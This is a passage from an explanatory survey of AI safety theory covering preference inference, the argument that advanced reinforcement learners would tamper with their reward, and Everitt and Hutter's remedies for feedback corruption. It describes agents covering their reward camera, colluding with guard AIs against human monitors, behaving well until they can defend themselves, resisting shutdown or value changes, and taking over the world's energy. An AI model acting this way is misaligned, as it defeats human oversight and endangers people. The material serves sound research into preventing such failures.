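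Applying p to R yields π, so any compatible pair must contain enough information to produce the person's behaviour. Each degenerate pair contains little else. In any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, the degenerate pairs therefore have descriptions within a small constant of the shortest possible length (Proposition 7).

Proposition 8 concerns reversed preferences. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does a pair with the reward function −R and a planner that flips the sign of its input before doing what p does. The flip takes only a few bits. If it takes 10, the prior can favour either R or −R by a factor of at most 1,024, and which one it favours depends on the language. Further observation doesn't change the ratio, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

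The remaining step is to show that a sensible account of a person is much longer than a degenerate one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this and support it informally. A sensible account has to specify each bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect how much people value chocolate more than how much they value wine. Psychologists and philosophers have long looked for a simple account without success. If the sensible account is 100 bits longer, a simplicity prior gives it about 10³⁰ times less weight than the degenerate one.

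Measuring simplicity by running time as well as length makes little difference, since the degenerate pairs can also run fast. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward function alone fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. A specially designed language could give the sensible account a very short description, but its designer would already need to know what that account is.

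### Mistaking means for ends

Even if people are fairly rational, a learner can go wrong by misunderstanding what their choices express. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that can't tell which may cook more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

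Their main example has three states:

| State | True reward | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Stay, or try to move to the instrumental state, which works with a small probability ε |
| Instrumental | −1 | Stay, or move to the terminal state |
| Terminal | M, a large number | It returns to the common state |

The best policy always tries to move on. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, it earns an average reward of about 1.12 per step. The instrumental state is unpleasant in itself but valuable because it leads to the terminal state.

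Suppose people compare single transitions, and their choices reflect both the immediate reward and the future rewards they expect. A common learning algorithm assumes that the choices reflect only the immediate reward. Theorem 2 of the paper shows that, with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the algorithm learns each state's value instead of its reward, up to a constant. In this example, the learned rewards relative to the common state are about 16.8 for the instrumental state and 18.9 for the terminal state. An agent can collect 16.8 at every step by staying in the instrumental state, but only about 2.1 by always moving on. It therefore stays and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

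Theorem 1 of the same paper shows that mixing even a little value into the learned reward has this effect if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Similarly, an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

These results are narrower than the others. The severe failures are shown only in this three-state environment, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge, and the theorem about learning assumes a particular model of human choice. They are also not impossibility results, because a learner that knew it had learned values, and knew how the states follow one another, could calculate the true rewards. The value of the instrumental state minus that of the terminal state is about −2.12, which is the true reward of −1 minus the best average of 1.12. The algorithm fails because it has the wrong model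 of what people's choices mean, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that any learner could get that model exactly right.

### How people manage

People infer each other's wishes from behaviour every day and often agree, even though the evidence is ambiguous. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

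Under this reply, values can be learned, provided that the learner starts with the right assumptions. Those assumptions would be enough by the paper's own standard, which counts an account of a person as reasonable if it agrees with human judgement. But human judgements differ, and it is hard to say which one the account should agree with. The paper cites a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a simple gamble and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

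People also have better evidence than an agent that learns only from reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that humans learn values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and what their parents tell them. Much of this evidence is decoupled, so a child can learn that something is bad even if it feels pleasant.

Looking at how someone reaches a decision might also help identify their values. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand, and Bob is betting as if his is even stronger. She calls. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The call is the same either way, but if Alice were a program, we could distinguish the two motives by checking whether it estimated its chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. That works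 only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest. For a human Alice, someone would first have to find the equivalent of those variables in her brain.

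## The argument that advanced agents will intervene in their reward

A robot that gets a reward of 1 whenever it stands in the shower can't tell from those rewards whether its designers like it there or its sensor has short-circuited. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably run experiments to settle such a question. They argued that it would learn that it can control its reward directly, then compete with people for the resources to protect that control.

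The theorems on maximal reward leave open whether an agent would discover how to corrupt its reward. The 2022 argument tries to answer that question and depends on six assumptions. Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, explained them in order in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

### A box that shows how good the world is

Suppose the designers have a magic box whose screen shows a number between 0 and 1, which is always an accurate measure of how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. If the agent still goes wrong, the cause is not that the designers misjudged the world.

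The designers point a camera at the screen. A program reads the number in the picture and sends it to the agent as its reward. Designers can give a chess program the rules of chess, but nobody has a program that simulates the real world, so the agent must learn how its actions change the number.

Cohen argues that an agent chooses its actions by running a program, so simply telling it to make the world better would require a program that does what that sentence means. He has seen no convincing proposal for writing one, but he doesn't claim that it is impossible. ChatGPT responds to written instructions, but its developers also trained it with rewards.

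At least two hypotheses explain the rewards the agent has received so far. The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera captures. The names refer to how far each cause is from the agent's computation. Cohen uses these two to represent a larger family, which includes the hypothesis that the reward equals the number sent down a wire after the program has read the picture.

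| Situation | Distal hypothesis predicts | Proximal hypothesis predicts | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box shows 0.6, nothing in the way | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Box shows 0.6, card reading "1" covers the camera | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

As long as nothing blocks the camera, the agent can't use its rewards to tell the two hypotheses apart, just as it couldn't by visiting the shower. It can tell them apart by holding up a card in front of the camera. The distal hypothesis assigns probability zero to the resulting reward of 1, so Bayes' rule eliminates it, however likely the agent thought it was before. No experiment of this kind can eliminate the proximal hypothesis, because the reward always comes through the camera.

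An agent that reaches this conclusion is right about its reward, because the proximal hypothesis correctly describes where the number comes from. The distal hypothesis describes what the designers meant the number to represent.

### Why the agent would run the test

Assumption 1 is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out in the first few rounds what each game rewards. In the University of Oxford's news article on the research, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, he adds that if people can think of possible answers, a very advanced agent should notice them too.

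Assumption 2 is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Cohen has designed an agent that violates this assumption, so he doesn't regard it as inevitable. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it unless someone deliberately prevents this.

Under assumption 3, the agent does not start out thinking that the distal hypothesis is far more plausible than the proximal one. Under assumption 4, it loses little reward by testing them. Suppose the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of only 0.01. Discovering that it is true would gain the agent 100 units of reward, while testing it when it is false would lose 0.5.

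```
expected gain from testing   =  0.01 × 100   =  1
expected cost of testing     =  0.99 × 0.5   =  0.495
```

The agent holds up a card even though it is 99 per cent sure that doing so is a waste of time. With these payoffs, the test is worthwhile if the agent sees more than about a 0.5 per cent chance that the card will make a difference.

A gain of 100 requires a long future. If honest work earns 0.9 a step and covering the camera earns 1, the agent gains 0.1 a step and needs 1,000 steps to collect 100. An agent that cared only about its next five rewards could gain at most 0.5. Its expected gain would be 0.005, so it would not run the test. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent breaks assumption 4, because an experiment takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about.

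The calculation also leaves out the risk of getting caught. If people notice the card and shut the agent down, it loses the 900 units it would have earned honestly over 1,000 steps. A chance of about 1 in 1,800 of this is enough to cancel the test's expected benefit. Looking further ahead doesn't help much, because it increases the possible loss as well as the possible gain. If the proximal hypothesis has a probability of 0.01 and the chance of shutdown is above 1 in 900, the test isn't worthwhile however far ahead the agent looks.

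Cohen considers assumption 4 very likely because a brilliant agent can usually find an experiment that risks little. In this example, such an experiment has to be one that people almost certainly won't notice or won't punish, so the assumption depends on human oversight as well as the agent's ability.

### From a covered camera to a contest over energy

The University of Oxford article describes an agent whose camera checks whether a person is smiling. Once the agent accepts the proximal hypothesis, its best plan is to control what the camera sees for as long as possible, so it glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens. The article compares the agent to a heroin addict, except that its judgement is unimpaired, so it can still plan and might eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph.

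Assumption 5 is that taking over the world is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough choice of actions. A sufficiently advanced agent would then probably find a way to do it. Assumption 6 is that such an agent is likely to beat a less capable opponent in any game that can be won.

People and the agent would compete for energy because the agent can always use more of it to make its reward a little safer. Suppose the agent has a 1 in a million chance of losing its maximal reward in the next million years, and more defences would cut that to 1 in 10 million. A reward maximiser would build them, even if the only remaining danger were a comet. People are reluctant to use energy, but the agent's objective doesn't penalise using it unless the designers find a way to add that penalty. People need some of the same energy to grow food, and Cohen concludes that they would probably lose the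 contest for it.

One of the interviewers objected that the agent could rewrite a line of its own code much more easily than take over the world. Cohen replied that people might notice the next day and shut the agent down, so a plan for lasting reward must also stop them from interfering. Ring and Orseau's agent with a delusion box has the same reason to protect itself.

The other interviewer asked whether the problem is simply that people might intervene, whichever hypothesis the agent believes. Cohen agreed that an agent convinced of the distal hypothesis might also seek power, but it would use it to raise the number on the box, which by assumption tracks how good the world is. If the reward were a person's satisfaction, taking over might be the wrong plan, since the person might not like it.

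### Which steps follow and which are judgements

Only part of the argument follows from its definitions:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Both hypotheses fit every reward received before the test | Follows from the set-up |
| The card refutes the distal hypothesis | Follows from the set-up |
| A reward maximiser runs a test whose expected gain exceeds its cost | Follows from the definition |
| 1. The agent thinks of both hypotheses | Judged likely for advanced agents |
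| 2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty | Judged likely, with known exceptions |
| 3. The agent has no large bias towards the distal hypothesis | Depends on the task |
| 4. The test is cheap | Judged very likely if the agent plans far ahead |
| 5. Taking over is possible | Judged probable |
| 6. The agent beats weaker opponents | Judged likely |

AIXI satisfies assumptions 1 and 2 by construction if both hypotheses are computable, because it considers every computable environment and plans optimally under its beliefs. Assumption 5 is about the world more than the agent, so no theorem about Bayesian learning could establish it.

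Cohen says the argument turns uncertainty about the future into uncertainty about its assumptions. He gives no probabilities for them, although he considers the outcome likely in practice. If each of the six assumptions had a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be 53 per cent. At 70 per cent each, it would be 12 per cent.

### Using other agents as guards

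Cohen argues that having other AI systems watch the dangerous one would not solve the problem, because guards much less capable than the agent would make no difference and more capable ones would have the same incentive to control their own rewards. The agent could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them forever if they kept quiet. He sees no reason for them to refuse, and thinks complicated game theory isn't needed to reach this conclusion.

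But the offer has to be credible. A guard that gets 0.9 a step for honest reporting, and would get nothing if the agent broke its promise, should accept only if it thinks the agent is more than 90 per cent likely to keep its word. Cohen's reply is stronger when the guards can verify the plan or have little to lose.

Cohen expects two equally capable agents to cooperate against people, because a defence against comets protects both rewards at once. Designers could try to prevent this by giving one agent the goal of thwarting the other, but he considers such a balance unstable. If both agents can influence the world only by showing text to people, the less trusted agent loses most of its influence as soon as people trust one more than the other, and nothing guarantees that the more trusted agent is the safer one.

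### When the agent infers a person's goal

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is the best-known assistance game, a set-up in which the agent has to infer the goal it serves. The 2022 paper lists inverse reinforcement learning among the approaches of concern, and Cohen extends the argument to it in the interview, although the lack of a reward signal to seize seems to remove the problem.

Here the agent receives a record of human actions through some machine. Under the distal hypothesis, the person chose those actions for their effects on the world. But the actions also reliably put human-like actions into the agent's machine, and under the proximal hypothesis, the person chose them for that purpose. An agent that believed this would take over the machine to keep human-like actions arriving. Cohen concedes that an agent is somewhat more likely to dismiss the proximal hypothesis from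 the start here than in the reward case.

The extension is also weaker because it is hard to find a test as decisive as the card. Cohen says only that the test would look slightly different. If the agent forges a record, it knows that the person didn't produce it, so the forgery is not evidence of what the person wants. If the person protests, the protest is one more human action in the record and fits the proximal hypothesis too. Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate account, in which a person wants exactly what they do, fits all evidence in much the same way.

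The choice between the two hypotheses therefore depends largely on the agent's prior, and a 1 per cent probability of the proximal hypothesis is less likely to lead to disaster. Suppose seizing the machine is worth 100 if the proximal hypothesis is true and −100 if the person cares about the world. The agent should seize the machine only if it gives the proximal hypothesis a probability above 50 per cent.

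A commenter on the 2026 announcement of AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation that studies variants of AIXI, raised further objections to the argument's treatment of assistance games. The commenter objected that the argument assumes the agent has unlimited ability to learn but the person can communicate only in the crudest way. It also ranks hypotheses about the person's goal by a rough analogy with AIXI, which is not a solution to assistance games. The commenter added that people know they perceive the world only through their senses, yet they still learn what others want.

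The comparison with people shows that such learning is possible, but not that an agent would manage it without the assumptions people share. The argument's defenders can also point to a difficulty that Cole Wyeth raises in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026). He notes that research on assistance games tends to treat the person as a basic element of the model, whereas a real agent receives signals from a physical terminal, and it is unclear how the agent should assign a goal to whatever is behind the terminal. Wyeth considers this the biggest open problem with the approach.

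### A bias towards the intended hypothesis

Assumption 3 is the easiest to break, and Cohen thinks it fails for a chess program. The program could explain its rewards by supposing that it gets them for winning at chess. It could also suppose that it is on a planet called Earth, where a computer simulates a chess game and sends a reward when it registers a win. The second explanation is so much more complicated that a rational agent would spend no time on it. It is also hard to see how the program could test that explanation through chess moves.

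An agent that works in the real world already needs a detailed model of cameras, computers and people, so the hypothesis that its reward depends on the camera takes little extra description. Cohen therefore expects the assumption to hold for general agents, even though it fails for narrow ones.

Under AIXI's simplicity prior, a small difference in description length can create a bias large enough to stop the test. In the earlier example, the test is worthwhile unless the odds against the proximal hypothesis exceed 200 to 1. Each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's prior weight, so the agent would skip the test if the proximal hypothesis took about 8 more bits to describe than its rival. If the possible gain were 100 million instead of 100, the difference would have to be about 28 bits, the length of three or four characters of text. This sensitivity helps designers if they can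 control the difference, but small changes in how the agent represents the world could also remove the protection.

One of the interviewers suggested creating the bias through training. The designers could hold pieces of paper in front of the camera and press a button to tell the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the proximal hypothesis could become "the reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which still fits everything the agent has observed. Each correction makes the proximal hypothesis a little more complicated and leaves the distal one unchanged, so enough of them might create the bias. Cohen said he would like people to investigate this.

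### Shaped by reward without seeking it

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, accepts that AIXI would kill people and then seize its reward forever, unless the reward were something like a constant. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that this matters little in practice because, as far as he knows, no real system approaches AIXI as people train it to become more intelligent.

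AIXI is defined to maximise reward. In the training methods Turner discusses, reward instead adjusts a neural network so that the computations that led to a rewarded action become more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. During training, the robot's network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens that processing.

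The robot may later learn that the button controls the reward, but according to Turner, this doesn't give it a reason to press the button. Pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and it would then put away less rubbish. A robot that cares about putting away rubbish would avoid that change, much as an aware agent that scores the future with its current reward function avoids changing that function.

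Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, such as reward without pizza over pizza without reward. He does not expect training to produce such systems by default. He answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He also points out that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people do not make that their aim.

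In the interview, Cohen replies that evolution is a slow and crude optimiser. It can test a behaviour only through real lives, and sperm banks have not existed long enough for people to have evolved in response to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world can test a policy in imagined situations before they occur. He expects better algorithms to discard policies that fall short of maximal reward much faster than evolution does.

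His other reply avoids the word "reward". A system that plays one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what it should achieve. That observation has a physical cause, which the system can interfere with. A chatbot that learned only to seek phrases such as "perfect, that's great" would have a reason to control what reaches its microphone, even if no one called those phrases a reward.

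This reply works for a system that keeps learning about its goal from feedback after deployment. It is less convincing for a network that acquired a fixed interest in rubbish during training and no longer looks for evidence about what to pursue. Cohen thinks that systems that can't see reward after deployment will be of limited use in some settings, and that an extremely capable reward maximiser is unlikely to arise without trying to maximise reward.

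A later note limits Turner's essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly. He also says that training on many tasks may strengthen thoughts about reward, because reward is common to all of them while rubbish matters in only one. He expects generally intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, but not as their main goal.

Even if Turner is right, people and the system may still compete for control. His collaborator Quintin Pope says in a footnote that the system would probably seek control of the button to stop people from changing its values.

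### Whether capable systems come to resemble AIXI

Wyeth argues the other side in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, while warning that his career gives him an incentive to favour AIXI. In his view, modern systems already have similar parts. Before developers use rewards to improve its behaviour, a large neural network is close to a black-box predictor. The networks don't receive rewards throughout deployment, but Wyeth says the laboratories want them to do longer tasks while continuing to learn. A capable system could then detect how well it was doing from the updates to its own network, or its developers could show it the rewards.

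Wyeth's main argument is about generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. People worry about neural networks only because they generalise well. Training pushes a system towards reward across a wide range of tasks. Wyeth argues that if the system generalises well from that experience, it should become something like AIXI in the limit. He asks why a change of date, for example, should alter the system's goal without also damaging its abilities.

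Wyeth also describes three ways this could fail. The process that delivered rewards in training may no longer exist in deployment, so the system's old goal may stop making sense. A system that becomes much more intelligent may reflect on its situation and stop caring about reward, but pretend otherwise until it can act safely. Or the system may always have had a different goal that coincided with reward until circumstances changed. After discussions with Cohen, Wyeth takes the second possibility and especially the third less seriously, but he says he is still confused about the question.

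The third possibility is hard to dismiss on the grounds Wyeth gives. A goal such as putting away rubbish isn't contrived in the way that a goal that changes on a certain date is. A false belief about the world tends to reduce a system's reward sooner or later, which gives training a chance to correct it. But a goal that differs from reward only in situations that never occur in training doesn't lower the system's reward during training. So even if a system generalises well about facts, its goal may not be reward.

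In the interview, Cohen answers that a capable agent would not commit itself so early. Suppose a video-game character has always found a star at the right-hand edge of the screen, then enters a level where the star is on the left. A rational agent would consider both "reach the star" and "go right", try one, and learn from the result. It can learn this way only if it still receives rewards in the new level.

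A commenter on Wyeth's essay objected that AIXI doesn't capture the problem of inner alignment, which is whether a trained system pursues the objective used to train it. AIXI is given its objective by definition. Wyeth replied that AIXI still has to learn how its rewards arise, and that a bad prior could leave it with a lasting false belief about this, which might look much like inner misalignment from outside. Cohen added that researchers first described inner misalignment within the AIXI framework, but that he doesn't consider it a likely problem for highly advanced agents.

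AIXI Labs goes further than Wyeth's essay. It believes that reinforcement learners that plan far ahead and never stop learning converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. It acknowledges that this claim needs more rigour and is unsure how closely, or by what path, such systems would converge. Its open questions include how limited computing power affects the preference for simple hypotheses, and how to model agents that reason about themselves as they improve.

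The last question matters especially here because intervening in reward means acting on the machine that contains the agent. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove that AIXI fails as a model of an agent inside its world in the ways commonly alleged. They focus on a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. If AIXI is a poor model of such agents, then anyone who proved that trained systems approach it would still need to explain which version they approach.

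### Reward as a message from a person

The commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement objected to the problem that AIXI solves. In practice, the commenter argued, developers use reward as a signal to get the behaviour they want. The difference between maximising reward and behaving as developers want doesn't matter for a game-playing program too weak to cheat, but it does for stronger systems. In the history-based problem, the agent only has to get high reward, and the reward doesn't have to communicate anything. The commenter was therefore not surprised that an ideal solution ignores what the designers were trying to communicate, and argued that safety research should start from assistance games.

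On this view, commercial pressure also favours systems that understand the signal. Developers have settled on training networks to predict data, then rewarding them over short episodes through a fairly secure channel. Short episodes are easier for people to judge than long ones, and the initial training makes it easier to predict how the system will generalise. Developers would have to keep these advantages, or find substitutes, before moving to more ambitious methods. The commenter would be interested to see a series of agents that become better at assistance games until one suddenly starts to ignore the signal.

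The 2022 argument partly answers this, because any message from a person has to reach the agent through something physical. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that designers could avoid the problem by specifying the reward more carefully, whereas the magic box already specifies it perfectly. The commenter's description of current practice supports Cohen on one point, since short episodes weaken assumption 4, but they disagree about whether developers will keep episodes short. In *The loss of control of AI*, the abstract of a March talk, Cohen (2026) warns that AI companies may be heading towards agents with an incentive to control their reward, and that the known remedies seem to reduce what a system can do.

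### Evidence from trained systems

There is little direct evidence. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, trained a language model further with reinforcement learning to study a related failure, in which a rule meant to keep an agent close to trusted behaviour stops restraining it. They found evidence that their theory was plausibly relevant in practice, but said the systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. Even if a more capable model cheated, that would not settle the dispute with Turner, because a model that exploits a faulty test may be seeking reward, or may have acquired a habit of passing tests because training rewarded passing them. To tell these apart, researchers would need to offer the model a choice between reward and the outcome that had always accompanied reward.

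Good behaviour is equally hard to interpret. Cohen doubts that moderately capable agents would cause smaller versions of the disaster, because people would shut them down as soon as they did anything that looked bad. An agent that wanted to control its reward but couldn't yet defend itself would therefore have a reason to behave well.

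## Agents that learn a reward function while they act

Designers who can't write a good reward function in advance can have the agent learn one from people while it acts. Later feedback can then correct mistakes, such as rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. But learning from feedback also adds a new risk, because the agent may corrupt the feedback through its actions.

Everitt and Hutter model this set-up in the 2018 report. At each step t, a human observes the situation and supplies data dₜ to train the reward predictor. The agent scores its plans with this predictor, as in current-reward-function optimisation, so it gains nothing by overwriting the reward signal.

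A human can provide some protection against false observations. If a robot fakes pictures of a clean room, a person who sees the dirt can send data that lowers the score the predictor gives such situations. The robot must then clean the room or find another way to fool the predictor. This protection disappears once the robot also controls that data.

In Everitt and Hutter's scenario, a city lets an AI manage its water, electricity, traffic and public funds. The AI learns what residents want from a web form. It discovers that it can also submit any number of preferences, and soon it uses the form to approve of everything it does, so the residents' answers count for less and less.

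Data can also mislead without being forged. A robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils might ask its supervisor a leading question that almost anyone would answer with "paper clips". A good predictor would ignore the answer because it contains no information, but a simple one would infer that the supervisor wants paper clips.

### Direct and indirect incentives

An agent has a direct incentive to corrupt its data if it prefers a corrupting policy because the corrupt data would mislead the predictor into giving high rewards. The incentive is indirect if the agent prefers the policy for any other reason. The city's AI has a direct incentive to fill in the form. A cleaning robot that takes a shortcut and unplugs the feedback terminal on the way has only an indirect incentive.

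The formal definition compares two policies that produce the same actions and observations with the same probabilities, in every candidate environment and for every possible true reward function. The policies differ only in the data that reach the predictor. The agent has a direct incentive if it values the two policies differently. Everitt and Hutter make this comparison possible by letting a policy choose how to corrupt the data separately from its ordinary action.

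Some simple remedies reduce the direct incentive, though each has a drawback. A predictor that learns slowly is harder to mislead, but it also takes longer to correct an agent that fakes its observations. A short-sighted agent has less time to benefit from corrupt data, but it can't make long-term plans.

### Three ways to score a plan

The report's main remedies change how the agent uses future data when it scores a plan. Let h be the actions and observations up to some future step k, and let RP(h | d) be the reward that the predictor gives after learning from data d. At step t, the agent can use one of three reward functions:

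```
stationary:       R(h) = RP( h | d₁ … dₜ₋₁ )
dynamic:          R(h) = RP( h | d₁ … dₖ )
counterfactual:   R(h) = Σ over d̃ of  ξ( d̃ | do(π₁ = default) ) · RP( h | d̃ )
```

The stationary function uses only the data the agent already has. The dynamic function adds the data the agent expects to receive if it follows the plan. The counterfactual function uses the data d̃ that the agent would have received under a fixed default policy, as estimated from everything it has observed.

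| Reward function | Result in its favour | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | No direct incentive for an unaware agent (Theorem 26) | The agent's goal changes as data arrive |
| Dynamic | No direct incentive if the predictor shares the agent's beliefs (Theorem 27) or the policies pass a test (Theorem 28) | A direct incentive without these conditions |
| Counterfactual | No direct incentive (Theorem 29) | The result depends on the default policy |

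### Ignoring future data

Theorem 26 holds because the stationary score depends only on old data, actions and observations, so two policies that differ only in their future data have the same value. The theorem requires an unaware agent, because an aware one would foresee that new data will change its later actions.

A stationary agent may abandon its plans because its goal changes with each new piece of data. Everitt and Hutter compare such an agent to a person who keeps making dental appointments and cancels each one at the last moment. An aware agent would try to prevent changes to its goal, for instance by incapacitating the people who supply the data. The report therefore recommends stationary functions only for unaware agents.

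Unaware agents have problems too. Suppose the agent has worked out that people disapprove of stealing, but the predictor hasn't learned this yet. A stationary agent may steal anyway and stop only after someone corrects the predictor. It also has no incentive to find out more about what people want.

Theorem 26 also does not rule out an indirect incentive. In Example 33, the predictor is a table of histories and their rewards. It returns the recorded reward for any history in the table, and the average of all recorded rewards for any other history. One action, a′, corrupts the table by adding an entry that gives a reward of 1 for taking a′ again at the next step.

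For example, suppose the table gives 0.4 for honest work and its entries average 0.45. The table has no entry for a′, so the agent scores a′ at 0.45 and tries it, without planning to corrupt the data. The table now gives 1 for a′ and still gives 0.4 for honest work, so the agent repeats a′. Each repetition adds another entry of 1, and the agent may continue forever if the rewards it expects afterwards are not much lower.

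Decoupled data, which describe situations other than the present one, can help. If the table already contains a reward of 0 for a′, the agent has a reason not to try it. More entries with low rewards for what follows a′ could discourage a second attempt. But Everitt and Hutter point out that one can always define a stronger action, a″, that overwrites enough of these entries to restart the loop.

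### Planning for future data

A dynamic agent expects the predictor to learn, so new data do not change its goal. It would not steal if it expected later feedback against theft, and it can be aware without wanting to stop the predictor from learning. The drawback is that it can also plan which data the predictor will receive.

Example 32 uses the same kind of table. The true reward is always below 0.5. One policy leaves the data alone, and another takes the same actions but adds an entry at every step that gives the current history a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 and the first step undiscounted:

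```
honest data:      at most  0.5 / (1 − 0.9)  =  5
corrupted data:            1 / (1 − 0.9)    =  10
```

The agent prefers the corrupting policy even though its behaviour is otherwise the same, so it has a direct incentive to corrupt. A model-free agent is most like the dynamic case.

### Why a Bayesian cannot plan to persuade itself

The table is easy to exploit because it believes whatever the agent writes in it. A Bayesian agent can't fool itself this way.

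Suppose an agent is 70 per cent sure that its supervisor wants pencils and not paper clips. It can ask a question that the supervisor answers correctly with probability 0.8:

```
chance of the answer "pencils"    =  0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2  =  0.62
belief after "pencils"            =  0.56 / 0.62            ≈  0.90
belief after "paper clips"        =  0.14 / 0.38            ≈  0.37
average belief after asking       ≈  0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.37  ≈  0.70
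```

Either answer changes the agent's belief, but the average of its possible future beliefs equals its present one. If the agent instead forges the answer "paper clips", it will see that answer whatever the supervisor wants, so the answer provides no evidence and the belief stays at 0.7.

Theorem 27 applies this to a dynamic agent whose predictor is part of the same Bayesian reasoner. The proof averages over all the data that might arrive, so each policy's value depends on the agent's present belief about the true reward function and on the probabilities of the agent's actions and observations. Those probabilities are by definition the same for both policies, so the two have equal value.

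The condition of identical behaviour is restrictive, and Everitt and Hutter call the set-up "somewhat contrived". Suppose the right product is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. An agent that always makes pencils expects 0.7 whether it lets the supervisor answer or forges the reply, which is the kind of comparison the theorem covers. An agent that makes whatever the answer suggests expects 0.8 from an honest answer but at most 0.7 from a forged one, so it has a reason to keep the answer honest. Everitt and Hutter expect integrated Bayesian agents generally to prefer informative data, which is often, but not always, uncorrupted.

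An agent may still prefer some outcomes because of corrupted data. The robot that was 90 per cent sure its designers liked it to stand in the shower would keep going there even if the rewards came from a short circuit. It is not planning to mislead itself, and Theorem 27 does not compare going to the shower with going to the kitchen, because they are different actions. Evidence from outside the shower could correct the robot, but Everitt and Hutter leave open how rich that evidence must be.

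A single Bayesian reasoner is also inconvenient to build. Engineers prefer separate components, and full Bayesian reasoning often takes too much computation.

### Testing for predictable changes of belief

Designers can keep the predictor separate and forbid policies that would predictably change its beliefs. Suppose the predictor starts at 0.7 for pencils and takes every answer at face value. If the agent plans to forge "paper clips", it knows that the predictor's belief will fall to 0.37. A policy passes the test only if, for every candidate reward function:

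```
predictor's present belief  =  agent's expectation of the predictor's future belief
```

Theorem 28 shows that an agent restricted to policies that pass the test has no direct incentive to corrupt its data. The proof replaces the predictor's expected future belief with its present belief, which removes the dependence on future data.

Honest policies can fail the test. Suppose the agent already knows that the supervisor will truthfully say "pencils". Asking would predictably raise the predictor's belief from 0.7 to 0.9, so asking fails the test. If the agent can predict everything the predictor will learn, there may be no policy that passes. A possible fix is to compare the predictor's expected belief with what it would be under a default policy.

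Corrupt policies can also pass the test. An agent could discard the supervisor's answer and report "pencils" at random 62 per cent of the time. The predictor's average belief would stay at 0.7, even though the reports would have nothing to do with what the supervisor wants.

### Value reinforcement learning

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) built an earlier version of this test into an agent. The agent takes one action, which leads to a state s. A person with utility function u sends the reward u(s), but the agent may have altered its sensor, so the reward r it sees may differ from u(s).

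The agent has a belief B about what will happen, including which reward it will see, and a belief C about which utility function is correct. It uses the observed reward to update C, then values the state by the updated belief:

```
V(a) = Σ over s, r, u of  B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)
```

On its own, this leaves the agent with the same values as an ordinary reward maximiser. After seeing reward r in state s, the agent keeps only the utility functions that give r in that state, so their average is r.

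In the paper's example, a chess agent can reach a neutral position or a lost one:

| Utility function | Belief in it | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| True one | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| False one | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The unrestricted agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to read 1, choosing evidence that favors the easier goal. Only the false utility function fits a reward of 1 in a lost position, so the agent becomes certain of that function and values the position at 1.

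The remedy is to allow only actions that keep the two beliefs consistent:

```
B(r | s) = C(r | s)   for every reward r and every state s the action may lead to
```

The tampered sensor will certainly read 1, but the agent gives only a probability of 1/3 to the lost position being worth 1. The condition therefore rules out the tampering. Lemma 13 shows that every allowed action leaves the expected belief about utility unchanged, and Theorem 14 uses this to simplify the value:

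```
V(a) = Σ over s, u of  B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)
```

The formula no longer includes the observed reward. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

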